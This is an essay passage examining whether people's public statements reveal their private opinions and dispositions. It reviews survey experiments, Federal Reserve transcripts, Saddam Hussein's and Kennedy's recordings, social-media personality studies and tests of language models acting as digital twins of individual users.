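An experiment can avoid relying on people's accounts of themselves by changing who they expect to see their answers and comparing the results. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) asked university students in California to rate their agreement with statements on sensitive subjects, including the removal of Confederate statues, reparations for slavery and the use of trigger warnings in class. Braghieri randomly promised some of them anonymity and hinted to the others that fellow students might see their answers next to their names. Braghieri (2023) registered a follow-up at San Diego in *PC 3*, in which the students promised anonymity read that nobody, "not even the research team", would match up their individual answers.

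The working paper, Braghieri (2021), describes the first round, at Santa Barbara. Answers in the public group were 0.24 standard deviations (about a quarter of the typical spread) closer to the end of the scale that students considered more acceptable on campus. Moderates and conservatives shifted significantly more than liberals, so the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as large in private as in public. Twins trained on the public answers would therefore make these students look more alike than they are.

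A shift doesn't by itself destroy information. Braghieri gives the example of letters of recommendation, which readers know are inflated and discount accordingly. If every student moved two points towards the acceptable end, anyone who knew this could subtract two points and recover the private answers. Information is lost when some students move a lot and others hardly at all, because the same public answer can then come from different private answers.

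Braghieri could check for this because the students had, as planned, made a choice involving money before the random assignment. They decided how much of $100 they would share with Athlete Ally, a group that campaigns for LGBTQ people in sport, if selected in a draw. The researchers would carry out the selected students' decisions. Private answers predicted both choices like this one and the students' demographic characteristics better than public answers did. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, puts the information loss in the published version of the study at 30 to 50 percent.

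This is probably the best evidence for the performance view, since it connects what people say in private to something they did. But it limits the view too, because the public answers kept at least half of the information in the private ones. Each student also answered under only one condition, so the experiment shows only how far groups moved. Someone building a twin would need to know how far a particular student moved.

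Even people who know the setting well have trouble guessing whose public answers differ from their private ones. Braghieri paid other students for accurate forecasts of the results. They could infer the average private answer from the public ones fairly well, but most didn't realise that political ideology was the most important factor in who had shifted. Their most common guess was that white and male students had shifted more than others, which the data didn't support. A builder who tried to correct Joan's posts by intuition might do no better.

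Morales and Samahita tested a broader group, 3,152 American adults, in 2021 and 2023. They asked about trans women in women's sports and whether people are too sensitive about race, then asked each participant for permission to post their answer on Twitter under their name. Only 24 percent agreed. About 40 percent of people with the most progressive views did, and moderates were the least willing. A collection of public statements on these subjects would therefore leave out most people, especially moderates.

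Participants who knew before answering that their views might appear in public gave answers about 0.05 further to the left on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was small, and it was clear only after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and party. It disappeared among participants who had first read about people losing their jobs over social media posts. Morales and Samahita suggest that the reading may have made these participants think about free speech and resist the pressure.

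In this study, selection seems to matter much more than adjustment, although fear can't explain all the refusals. Moderates, for example, tended to say they weren't interested in the issues or didn't use social media much. Being asked to let a researcher post your name and opinion is also stranger than the requests most people get online.

### Central bankers who learned that they had an audience

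Unlike survey participants, who have little at stake, members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, had careers and reputations to think about. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts of every meeting were in an archive. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

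Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared what the 19 serving members said in the four years before the discovery and the four years after. In the part of the meeting where members debate interest rates, each member spoke about 30 percent more words and cited 45 percent more numbers after the discovery, but made 16 percent fewer separate statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. Members had apparently begun to read out prepared remarks instead of arguing back and forth.

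These averages have weaknesses because staff lightly edited the transcripts after 1993, which might have removed short interjections, and the economy the members were discussing had also changed. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with veterans who attended the same meetings. Newer members have less established reputations, so publication should affect them more. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, had said that a young president with a career to build and a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

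Newer members did react more strongly. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience, they cut back further on statements and questions in the policy debate and kept to a narrower range of topics. Hansen and colleagues measured disagreement with a statistical model that used the topics a member discussed to estimate how likely the member was to be dissenting from Greenspan's proposal. By this measure, newer members became about 3.5 percent more likely, relative to veterans, to go along with the proposal. The measure showed no clear change for the committee as a whole.

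Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication also made newer members prepare better, and that this mattered at least as much as the conformity. In the earlier part of the meeting, where members present their reading of the economy, newer members brought more figures and covered more topics than before. Greenspan and the others also took up newer members' topics more often afterwards. The later transcripts would probably give a twin trained on them better evidence of what a newer member knew about the economy, but worse evidence of where that member disagreed.

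Some of the disagreement may have moved to unrecorded conversations. The governors, who work together in Washington, cast 208 dissenting votes from 1957 to 2013, but Calomiris (2020) points out that they almost stopped dissenting after 1993. Regional bank presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents between 1994 and 2013. Calomiris argues that members now settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The timing fits the publication of the transcripts, though a count of votes can't show that publication was the cause. Private negotiation among governors can't explain the changes that Hansen and colleagues found, because those changes were stronger among the regional presidents alone.

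Members of this committee vote in front of each other, so their votes, like their speeches, may be performances rather than their real opinions. Laurence Meyer, a governor in the 1990s whom Hansen and colleagues quote, recalled listening closely to the discussion because it might persuade him, though too late to change his vote that day.

### The identification problem

The evidence so far suggests that audiences affect what people say, by amounts that differ from person to person. To correct a twin for this, a builder would have to work out from someone's words how much of the stated opinion is due to the audience. The simplest way to set this up is

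expressed stance = disposition + audience effect

Suppose the positions of two of Joan's colleagues, Ana and Tom, on the driving charge are scored from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour). Ana's disposition is +2, but she expresses +1 at work because her manager dislikes the charge. Tom's disposition is +1, and he also expresses +1 at work because he doesn't care what the manager thinks. If the city held a secret ballot on a charge so high that only people at +2 or above would accept it, Ana would vote for it and Tom would vote against it.

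Economists call this an identification problem. More than one explanation fits the data equally well, and more data of the same kind won't show which is right. A builder who has only Ana's and Tom's statements at work has the same evidence about both, so their twins will give the same answer. If that answer is +1, it is right for Tom and wrong for Ana. A thousand more statements would average out the effects of Ana's tiredness and good moods, but each would still contain the pull of −1. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees described the same difficulty from a reader's side: "If someone is moderating their opinion, I wouldn't really know it".

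Suppose that the builder also obtains Ana's messages to her friends, who are keen on the charge, and that she expresses +3 to them. There are now two equations:

+1 = disposition + effect of colleagues

+3 = disposition + effect of friends

Subtracting the first from the second gives 2 = effect of friends − effect of colleagues. The builder has learned that her friends pull her two points further towards the charge than her colleagues do. But the disposition has cancelled out, and all of these combinations remain possible:

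| Disposition | Effect of colleagues | Effect of friends |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +2 |
| +2 | −1 | +1 |
| +3 | −2 | 0 |

The second row is the true one, but we can't tell that from Ana's words. A third audience wouldn't help, because it would add a third unknown effect along with a third equation. Tom expresses +1 to both friends and colleagues. This shows that the two audiences affect him equally, but both could be lowering what he expresses by a point.

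The builder has to bring in something from outside the record, usually the assumption that one audience has no effect. Assuming this of Ana's friends puts her disposition at +3, and assuming it of her colleagues puts it at +1. Both estimates are wrong because neither audience is neutral. Braghieri's experiment also needs an assumption of this kind, that students promised anonymity say what they think. But it is much easier to believe that an anonymous questionnaire has no effect than that a group of friends with strong opinions has none.

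A builder might instead use an estimate from other people. If experiments showed that employees with a disapproving manager shift their answers by half a point on average, the builder could add half a point to both twins. Both twins would then answer +1.5, which is half a point too low for Ana and half a point too high for Tom, but the average for the office would be right. Corrections like this could help a pollster who wants a total, but they wouldn't show how the two colleagues differ.

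Real records contain more than a single number, and Ana might reveal her private position by hesitating or changing the subject when the manager comes in. A model could in principle detect such signs, but it would first have to learn what they mean from people whose private positions have been measured.

### Topics without much pressure

One objection is that most topics carry little social pressure, so the audience effect is usually close to zero and public words are usually good evidence. Some of the same studies support this. In Morales and Samahita's first experiment, the treatments had no effect on responses to a statement about letting vaccinated people travel without testing or quarantine. When Wang and colleagues asked participants to describe gaps between their posts and their beliefs, 171 of the 390 said that there was no gap or that they didn't post. Even on the topics Braghieri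 chose for their sensitivity, the average shift was modest.

The objection is probably right about most of what people write. There is little reason to doubt someone's posts about gardening, for example. But people often want simulations for the subjects where the pressure to perform is greatest. Pollsters ask about race, immigration and voting, where answers can depend on who is asking and how. An employer might want to simulate what staff really think of a reorganisation because they won't say it in a meeting.

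It is also hard to tell in advance which subjects are safe. After Wang and colleagues controlled for perceived support, audience size and the other factors, people were not clearly more likely to stay silent on politics or religion than on the environment. How many of their connections they expected to agree with them predicted silence much better than the subject did. A charge for driving into the city centre wouldn't appear on most lists of sensitive topics, yet Joan faces opposing pressures over it from her followers and her manager. To know when to trust her posts, a builder would have to know what each of her audiences thinks about each subject, and her posts contain only part of that information.

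## The view that public words reveal lasting dispositions

On the opposing view, no single post matters much, so a builder doesn't have to decide which of Joan's posts to trust. Joan can choose what to tell her followers about the driving charge, but it is much harder for her to control, over years of posting, how often she sounds worried, how quickly she takes offence and how she treats people who disagree with her. Habits like these are dispositions, and a twin that learned them would have learned something real about Joan even if it got her vote wrong.

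One argument for this view is that nobody can control everything they say. One of Labov's New Yorkers, a trained actor, couldn't keep up his chosen pronunciation of r once he read fast, and temper is probably no easier to control. The other argument is that people have good reason to be consistent. Someone who tells each audience something different has to remember what she told whom, and people stop believing her if they compare notes. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* describes this accountability as a limit on how far people misrepresent themselves, particularly on Facebook, where most of a user's friends also know them offline. The limit is weaker for Joan, since most of her followers have never met her and can't see her driving to work.

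Some features of public language seem to last. *Latent human traits in the language of social media* derived five dimensions along which users' everyday wording differs, and found them stable over time and useful for prediction. But someone who performs for the same followers for five years will also sound the same throughout, so stability alone can't show whether the wording reflects disposition or performance. Separating the two explanations requires a record of how the same person talks without that audience.

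### Saddam Hussein's speeches and tapes

Saddam Hussein is one of the few people who left both a large public record and a private one that they never expected outsiders to hear. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces found thousands of recordings of his private meetings and telephone calls. He wanted to keep track of what his ministers had promised, and in January 1981, after a frustrating series of calls with his general staff, he ordered his officials to record every call.

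In 2014 the political scientists Stephen Dyson and Alexandra Raleigh used these tapes to test whether his public speech had been a good guide to his private beliefs. They collected 330,000 words from his speeches and interviews on international affairs between 1977 and 2000, and 58,000 words from transcripts of what he said in private. Software then searched both sets for particular verbs and phrases and calculated four scores:

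- Image of others is the balance between friendly and hostile verbs when he described what other people and states did. A low score means that he saw a hostile world.
- Image of self is the same balance for actions by himself and Iraq. A low score means that he preferred conflict to cooperation.
- Belief in control is the share of all his verbs that described actions by himself or Iraq. Leaders who score high tend to think they can shape events.
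- Conceptual complexity compares words such as "approximately" and "possibility" with words such as "absolutely" and "certainly". A low score suggests black-and-white thinking.

Dyson and Raleigh compared each score with the average for 110 world leaders. In the table, 0 is that average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Measure | All topics, private | All topics, public | United States, private | United States, public |
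|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of others | −1.21 | −1.05 | −0.79 | −2.11 |
| Image of self | −1.87 | −1.27 | −4.53 | −1.13 |
| Belief in control | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Conceptual complexity | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

They made the same comparison for his remarks on Iran and on Israel, which gave 16 pairs of scores. In 13 of the 16, the private and public scores fell on the same side of the leaders' average. Saddam was hostile and sure of his influence in both settings, and Dyson and Raleigh conclude that he was largely the same political actor in public and in private. An analyst who had dismissed his speeches as propaganda would have been wrong about his general outlook.

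The exceptions were that he spoke in more complex terms in private, both overall and about the United States, and was more definitive in public. He also claimed more influence over Israel in public than among his officials, which Dyson and Raleigh think may have been deliberate. The difference in complexity might have little to do with belief, since people simplify for a crowd, much as Bell's newsreaders changed how they pronounced their t's for a different station. The public and private texts also had different translators, who may have treated a word like "approximately" differently.

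Thirteen matches out of 16 is a weaker result than it sounds. Tossing a coin would produce about 8, and the scores for all topics partly repeat the scores for the three countries. Saddam was also so hostile by the standards of other leaders that his public and private scores on the two image measures were almost bound to fall on the same side of the average, as they did in all eight comparisons. His scores for belief in control and complexity matched in only five of eight, and in one of those five his private score was exactly average.

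Two scores can fall on the same side of an average and still differ widely. Dyson and Raleigh report that 13 of the 16 pairs were within one standard deviation, although their published scores seem to give 12. Three of the four wider gaps concern the United States. Saddam described the US as more hostile in public than in private, and Iraq's own conduct as less aggressive by 3.4 standard deviations. Dyson and Raleigh call most of these differences of degree, which is fair, since he was hostile to the US in both settings. The private text about the US is only 7,023 words, so a few heated meetings could have moved the score a good deal. Still, a model of Saddam built from his speeches would have sounded right about the world in general and been least reliable on the US, whose analysts most wanted to understand him.

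His closed meetings had an audience too. The officials there owed him their positions, and he had reasons to look resolute in front of them. Dyson and Raleigh accept that he may have performed for his advisers as well as for the crowd, and suggest that ruling this out would take diaries or something similarly intimate. The agreement between the two records therefore shows that his outlook didn't depend on one particular audience, but not that he would have scored the same without one.

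Knowing someone's worldview is also not enough to predict what they will do. Dyson and Raleigh write that identifying a worldview is far from foreseeing an action on a specific date against a specific target, because a leader can be hostile to a state but, out of prudence, have no intention of attacking it. Similarly, a twin might correctly infer from Joan's posts that she cares about the city and distrusts her council, but still fail to predict how she will vote on one charge.

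### Kennedy before and during the missile crisis

Saddam was a dictator whose listeners could not contradict him, so he may have had less reason than most politicians to adjust what he said. The case of John F. Kennedy, who had a taping system installed in the White House, is a better test of whether the result extends to elected leaders. Renshon compared Kennedy's public and private speech in *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs* (2009), and Dyson and Raleigh cite the comparison as further evidence that the two match.

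Marfleet (2000), in *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found less agreement. An operational code is a leader's beliefs about what political life is like and how best to act in it. Marfleet measured Kennedy's with the verb-coding scheme that later produced the two image scores for Saddam. Kennedy's code differed between public and private sources and changed during the crisis in October 1962. Marfleet reports evidence of Kennedy's "initial private belligerence".

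The two findings are compatible if public speech is a good guide to a leader's usual outlook but a poor one to the first days of an emergency. Simulations would then be less useful for predicting decisions, because leaders make many of their most important decisions in emergencies.

The belligerent Kennedy isn't necessarily the real one, though. *What do you really think?* (Dorf, 2010) discusses how Afghanistan's president, Hamid Karzai, responded to the American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published. According to the New York Times, Karzai held that people may say things casually in private that don't reflect their considered views. Dorf notes that this is almost the opposite of conventional wisdom and thinks it is right at least some of the time. It seems right about Kennedy, who chose a naval blockade over an air strike after several days of argument. His first private reaction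 was a poorer guide to what he did than the position he reached by the end. A public statement that someone has thought about, and will have to defend, can be closer to how they will act than a private remark.

### Whether Facebook profiles show the person

Unlike presidents and dictators, ordinary people don't have speechwriters. The best-known test of whether their public words reveal their dispositions comes from Back et al. (2010), who tested two competing hypotheses about social media profiles. If people use their profiles to display an idealised self, strangers who read a profile should see the person its owner would like to be. If profiles extend ordinary social life, strangers should form a roughly accurate impression of the owner. Back et al. expected a false profile to be hard to keep up, because friends write on it too and would notice.

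Back et al. studied 236 people aged 17 to 22, of whom 133 used Facebook in the United States and 103 used similar German sites. They saved each profile before mentioning social networks to its owner, so that the owner could not edit it first. Nine or ten research assistants then rated each owner from the profile on the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. Owners rated themselves twice, once as they were and once as they would ideally like to be. Four friends of each American owner also rated the owner, and Back et al. combined these ratings with the owner's own to estimate what the owner was really like.

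The table gives correlations across people. The right-hand column shows how closely the strangers' impressions matched the owner's ideal self after Back et al. removed what the ideal and actual selves had in common.

| Trait | Impression and actual personality | Impression and ideal self |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.27 | −0.02 |
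| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Neuroticism | 0.13 | 0.11 |

None of the figures for the ideal self was statistically significant, and neither was the 0.13 for neuroticism, a trait that strangers find hard to judge in any setting. The figures for the other four traits were significant. All of these figures are based on the averaged impressions of a group of raters. A single rater did worse, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.25.

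This is good evidence against the idea that profiles are mostly wishful thinking, but a performance needn't be idealised. Joan's posts in favour of the charge leave out a car journey that her followers would dislike, but they don't describe the woman she would like to be. The raters also saw photographs and friends' comments, so a model that gets only the owner's words has less information. And the German sample had no friends' ratings, so a student with a flattering view of herself could have expressed it in both her profile and the questionnaire and been counted as accurately portrayed.

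Later studies are less favourable. Michikyan et al. (2014) report that college students presented a false self on Facebook as well as their real and ideal selves, and that students with more self-doubt and emotional ups and downs presented the false self more. Harris and Bardey (2019), in *Do Instagram Profiles Accurately Portray Personality?*, found that strangers' impressions of Instagram users differed from the users' descriptions of themselves. Instagram is built around pictures, which people can select and edit more easily than a running conversation with friends. How well a particular twin captures a person's dispositions may therefore depend on which site its data came from.

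### Whether language models can find the signal

If strangers can form a roughly accurate impression from a profile, a language model might do so from the text alone. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook updates and asked them to estimate each person's Big Five personality traits without any worked examples. The estimates correlated with users' own scores at 0.29 on average, about as well as those of software trained for the task.

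A digital twin has the harder task of answering questions as the person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on 125 Facebook users who had each written at least 25 posts, about 870 words on average. A model received one user's posts and answered a 60-question personality questionnaire as that user, with 12 questions for each trait. The researchers converted the answers into trait scores from 1 to 5 and measured how far these were from the user's real scores. They tested GPT-4 and three small open models, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

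What makes the study useful is its baselines. In one, the model answered the same questionnaire without seeing any posts. In another, no model was involved, and a program drew each score at random from the distribution found in an earlier survey of more than 130,000 people. These are some of the average errors with and without posts, so lower is better:

| Model and trait | How the questions came | Without posts | With posts |
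|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, openness | One at a time | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4, openness | One at a time | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, agreeableness | One at a time | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Llama, agreeableness | All at once | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| Mistral, extraversion | All at once | 1.32 | 0.88 |

Posts helped in some cases but not others. Gemma scored slightly better on openness without any information about the user than GPT-4 did with the user's posts. The largest improvements, for Llama and Mistral, started from very poor scores. Without posts, those models had to answer questions about "yourself", so the posts may have helped only by prompting them to answer like a human, rather than like that particular user. Giving them another user's posts would test this.

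The models mostly stayed close to what is typical of people in general or to their own default answers. Di Cursi and colleagues saw this when they split the users by their real scores. GPT-4's error on openness averaged 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. Drawing a score at random would have been more accurate for that last group.

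### How a low average error hides this

Facebook users in this sample were unusually open, with a median score of 4.25 out of 5. Suppose, to simplify, that a quarter of them score 3, half score 4.25 and a quarter score 5. A model that gives every user 4.25 is wrong by 1.25 for the first group, by 0 for the second and by 0.75 for the third:

(¼ × 1.25) + (½ × 0) + (¼ × 0.75) = 0.50

That matches GPT-4's average error without using any information about the users. All the mistakes are about people who differ from the rest, the only people for whom an individual twin is worth building.

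Beating random draws is weak evidence that a model has captured an individual's disposition, because guessing the average for everyone also beats them. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing the average gives an error about 29 percent smaller than drawing at random from the same curve, since random draws add variation of their own. The random baseline for openness had an error of 0.68, so guessing the average would give an error of about 0.48. Gemma and GPT-4 had errors of 0.49 and 0.50 with posts.

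The same arithmetic explains how Peters and Matz could find a signal in Facebook posts when Di Cursi and colleagues found so little. With a correlation of r, the best use of the information reduces the typical error to √(1 − r²) times what it would be if everyone were assigned the average score. For r = 0.29 that is 0.96, an improvement of 4 percent. Measuring average error in 125 people can't reliably detect a signal that small. Di Cursi and colleagues chose not to report correlations because these can look weak on a short scale even when the errors are small, but correlations would have shown whether the models could put users in the right order.

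A sensible forecaster with weak evidence also stays near the average. If 870 words reveal only a little about someone's openness, the best guess is a little above or below average, and it will be badly wrong for people whose openness is unusually high or low. So large errors at the extremes don't prove that a model didn't use the posts. The comparison with the no-posts condition is better evidence of whether it did.

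*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) shows that a model's predictions can have small errors yet correlate weakly with people's actual answers. Three models read interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences, then predicted each person's answers to ten personality questions. DeepSeek had the smallest errors on several questions but the lowest correlations on average, often near zero or negative. The highest correlation for any model on any question was 0.27. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found a similar problem with twins built from fuller questionnaire data. GPT-4.1 predicted the average answer to each question well but explained only 4.44 percent of the variation in how individuals departed from that average.

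### Where the models did better

GPT-4 was the main exception in the November 2026 study. When it answered all the questions at once, the posts helped it most on agreeableness with the least agreeable users. A model that drifts to the average would get those users wrong. Llama and Mistral showed something similar on conscientiousness, but only for part of the range.

Di Cursi and colleagues also ran an easier test, in which they gave the models the user's real Big Five scores instead of posts. GPT-4 then answered accurately as users with low, middling and high extraversion and neuroticism, but less consistently on the other three traits. The small models still drifted towards the average for at least some users. Part of the failure is therefore in acting out a personality rather than detecting one, and more candid posts would not fix that part.

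Longer texts didn't reliably help. When Di Cursi and colleagues fed GPT-4 the six longest texts piece by piece, its error fell for some users and traits, stayed flat for others and sometimes rose. Six people are too few to show much about whether a ten-year archive would help. The models were also old or small by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers expect newer ones to do better, especially with long inputs and explicit profiles.

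How the model reads the text also matters. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that scores agreed better with people's self-reports when the models were more sophisticated and more customised for the task. General models with no customisation did worst. This suggests that at least some of the failures come from the method, and that the text contains more information about personality than an uncustomised model extracts.

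The most encouraging result comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in March 2026. It used commercial models without special training to score people's personalities from their spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with people's self-reports at least as well as ratings by people who know them usually do. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, the scores also predicted emotions, stress, social behaviour and whether someone had received a mental health diagnosis. These results make it unlikely that the models were only matching the way people like to describe themselves.

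But the people in that study were saying whatever came to mind, or describing their day, at the request of researchers rather than for an audience of followers. They had little reason to leave out ordinary details like the drive to work. The study is therefore strong evidence that a person's words reveal lasting dispositions, but much weaker evidence that words chosen for the public do.

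## The view that a person has no audience-free self to copy

The performance view and the disposition view disagree about whether Joan's public words show what she is really like, but both assume that she has one real self. A more radical view denies this. Dispositions depend on circumstances, which usually include who else is there. On this view, Joan's position on the driving charge consists entirely of what she is disposed to do in front of her followers, at work and in the booth, and there is no self behind those dispositions for a twin to copy.

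Joan can still be predictable. If she hedged at work on some days and picked fights on others, for no reason, there would be no pattern for a twin to reproduce. The view is useful to someone building a twin only if a person changes between situations in a stable way, and psychologists have tested whether people do.

### If-then profiles

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists mostly failed to find the consistent behaviour they expected personality to produce. They expected the most talkative child at lunch, for example, to be the most talkative at games too. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes how Theodore Newcomb kept daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. His results, published in 1929, showed an average correlation of only about 0.14 between the boys' behaviour in one situation and in another. Walter Mischel reviewed decades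 of similar findings in a 1968 book, which many colleagues took as an attack on the whole idea of personality.

The usual response was to average each person's behaviour over many situations and treat the variation as error. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare this to studying only the climate. San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles on average, but knowing that is little help in forecasting tomorrow's weather. Mischel and Shoda looked for personality in the variation itself, in patterns of the form "if A, then she does X, but if B, then she does Y", which they call if-then profiles.

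Their main evidence came from another summer camp, a residential programme for children with behaviour problems. Observers watched children aged 7 to 13 over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. The researchers defined situations by what happened to the child rather than by place, because very different things can happen in the same dining hall. They asked children and staff to describe one another and noted the conditions people mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". From these they chose five events: being teased or threatened by another child, being approached by another child in a friendly way, and being praised, warned or given a time-out by an adult.

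Nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so to isolate what was particular to each child, the researchers scored each child against the camp's average for each event. They then split each child's record into two parts and correlated the five scores from one part with the five from the other. If a child's variation across events were only noise, these correlations should average about zero.

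Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than other children when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly and not especially aggressive when an adult gave a warning. The two parts of the record correlated at 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28. The table gives averages for all the children and a harder test that used only the three unpleasant events.

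| Behaviour | All five events | Three unpleasant events |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 (could be chance) |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 (could be chance) |

If both parts of the record are equally noisy, a correlation like this is roughly the share of the variation that is stable. About half of the pattern in verbal aggression was therefore stable, but only a fifth of the pattern in friendly talk. These children were in the programme because of problems such as aggression, so their profiles may be sharper than other people's. The data are good evidence that if-then profiles exist, but weaker evidence that they are precise enough to predict what one person will do next.

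Most people feel that they are much the same person everywhere, but this may not count against this view, because the feeling may come from varying across situations in the same way each time. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of 63 college students whose conscientiousness had been recorded in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who thought of themselves as consistent were no more consistent from one setting to another than the other students. But their if-then profiles were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, compared with close to zero for the others.

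### Large swings around a steady average

*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) describes a way to measure how much adults vary in ordinary life. Participants carry a small device for a few weeks and, several times a day, rate how extraverted, agreeable or conscientious they are being at that moment on a scale from 1 to 7.

The typical person's behaviour varied from moment to moment about as much as their moods did, and more than people's averages differed from each other. Yet each person's average was almost identical from one week to another, with correlations across people of around 0.9. Fleeson concluded that both sides of the old dispute were right, because traits predict how someone usually acts well but what they are doing at a given moment poorly.

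Averaging explains how both can be true. Suppose that people's behaviour at one moment correlates with their behaviour at another at r = 0.3, which is about what earlier studies had found. If we average k moments for each person and compare that with the average of another k moments, the correlation should be

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This gives 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 0.68, for 5 moments and 6 ÷ 6.7, or 0.90, for 20. The result rises with more moments because the momentary ups and downs cancel out and the small difference between people remains.

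A twin that had learned only Joan's averages could therefore predict her typical month very accurately but Tuesday's staff meeting poorly. The same arithmetic may explain why Saddam Hussein's general outlook matched in public and private, while the scores for one country, based on far fewer words, sometimes didn't. Joan's averages are little help in predicting her vote because it is a single moment.

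The steady averages are also a problem for the radical view, because something about Joan seems to stay the same whoever she is with. Mischel accepts this, and argues that a theory of personality has to explain both a person's overall level and the shape of their profile. A stricter defender of the radical view could answer that an average depends on which situations go into it. Most people have the same colleagues, family and commute from week to week, and Joan's average might change if she changed jobs. Comparing one ordinary week with another can't show whether it would. Fleeson also relied on people's ratings of themselves, and only presumes that the swings are responses to situations.

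### Belief as a bundle of dispositions

Opinions look like a harder case for this view than temper does. A child can be fierce with adults and gentle with other children, but it seems that Joan must either believe the charge is a good idea or not.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of belief in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) leaves room for a third possibility. For Ryle, believing that the ice on a pond is thin means being disposed to tell people so, but also to skate warily, imagine accidents and do many other such things. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, adds dispositions to feel and think in certain ways, such as being surprised if the ice holds.

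These dispositions usually go together, so nobody has to choose between them. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2010) considers people whose dispositions conflict. Someone may sincerely assert that all races are intellectually equal, yet be disposed to act as if their own were superior. Schwitzgebel argues that it is not quite right to say either that this person has the belief or that they lack it. Joan may be in a similar state. She means what she posts about clean air and is pleased when another city brings in a charge, but she votes against one in her own city. If Schwitzgebel is right, a twin that has to answer "for" or "against" will be partly wrong either way.

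Other philosophers would describe Joan differently. Intellectualists, whose view Jack Marley-Payne rejects in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, tie belief to speech and conscious judgement because they think only states involved in language and conscious thought are intelligent enough to count as beliefs. They would say that Joan believes what she sincerely posts and fails to act on that belief when she votes. Darrell Rowbottom argues in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* that confidence itself might change with context. Someone who has said that death is not bad may tremble when it is close, and may really be less sure at that moment. Joan's confidence in the charge might likewise drop once she is in the booth.

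A list of a person's beliefs may also not be enough to simulate them. In *Belief in Character Studies*, Curry (2022) discusses Atticus Finch and Bob Ewell, two characters in Harper Lee's novels who share the same racist beliefs but live them out very differently. Curry argues that existing dispositional accounts can't explain this difference. A twin could get all of Joan's opinions right and still be wrong about how she acts on them.

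These philosophers could agree about everything Joan does in every setting and still disagree about which part of it to call her belief. Someone building a simulation of Joan can leave that question open if the model predicts what she does in every setting, but a pollster has to settle it because the questionnaire allows her only one answer.

### One person's values in different chats

The studies of children at a camp and students with a rating device did not use message archives like the ones builders use. In *Value Faces*, published in September 2026, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh looked for something like an if-then profile in people's own chats. Eighteen participants supplied 79 chat logs from services such as WhatsApp, Discord and Slack, each from one relationship with another person or a group.

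The software splits a log into conversations wherever two hours pass without a message. A language model then reads each conversation and rates how strongly the participant expresses each of ten basic values, such as achievement, security, tradition and benevolence. It gives a rating from 1 to 5, or records that there is no evidence. The software averages the ratings for each relationship, giving more weight to conversations that reveal more, so someone with four logs gets four value profiles.

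Koo and colleagues first checked whether the profiles differed. They built each profile from 70 percent of the conversations and had a simple program assign the remaining ones to the relationship with the most similar profile. It was correct 36.8 percent of the time, compared with 23.0 percent for guessing. After allowing for participants having different numbers of relationships, the researchers estimated that the program's odds of being correct were twice those of guessing (an odds ratio of 2.00). The program did better than chance for 16 of the 18 participants.

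Some of this success may have little to do with how the participants changed. One of them scored high on achievement in a Discord group about speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible) and explained that this was just what the group talked about. The language model also read the other person's messages for context, so that person's values could have influenced the ratings. Because the researchers chose the held-out conversations at random rather than taking the latest ones, the test also doesn't show that a profile built from this year's messages would fit next year's, which is what a twin would need.

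A better example is a participant who had worked on two group projects with similar classmates but in different roles. He scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in the project he led than in the other.

Koo and colleagues also tested whether participants saw these differences in themselves. Before seeing any results, participants rated up to ten statements of the form "I show more [Value A] toward [Context X] than [Context Y]" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Across the 174 responses, the odds of stronger agreement were 1.78 times as high for each additional standard deviation in the difference that the software had found.

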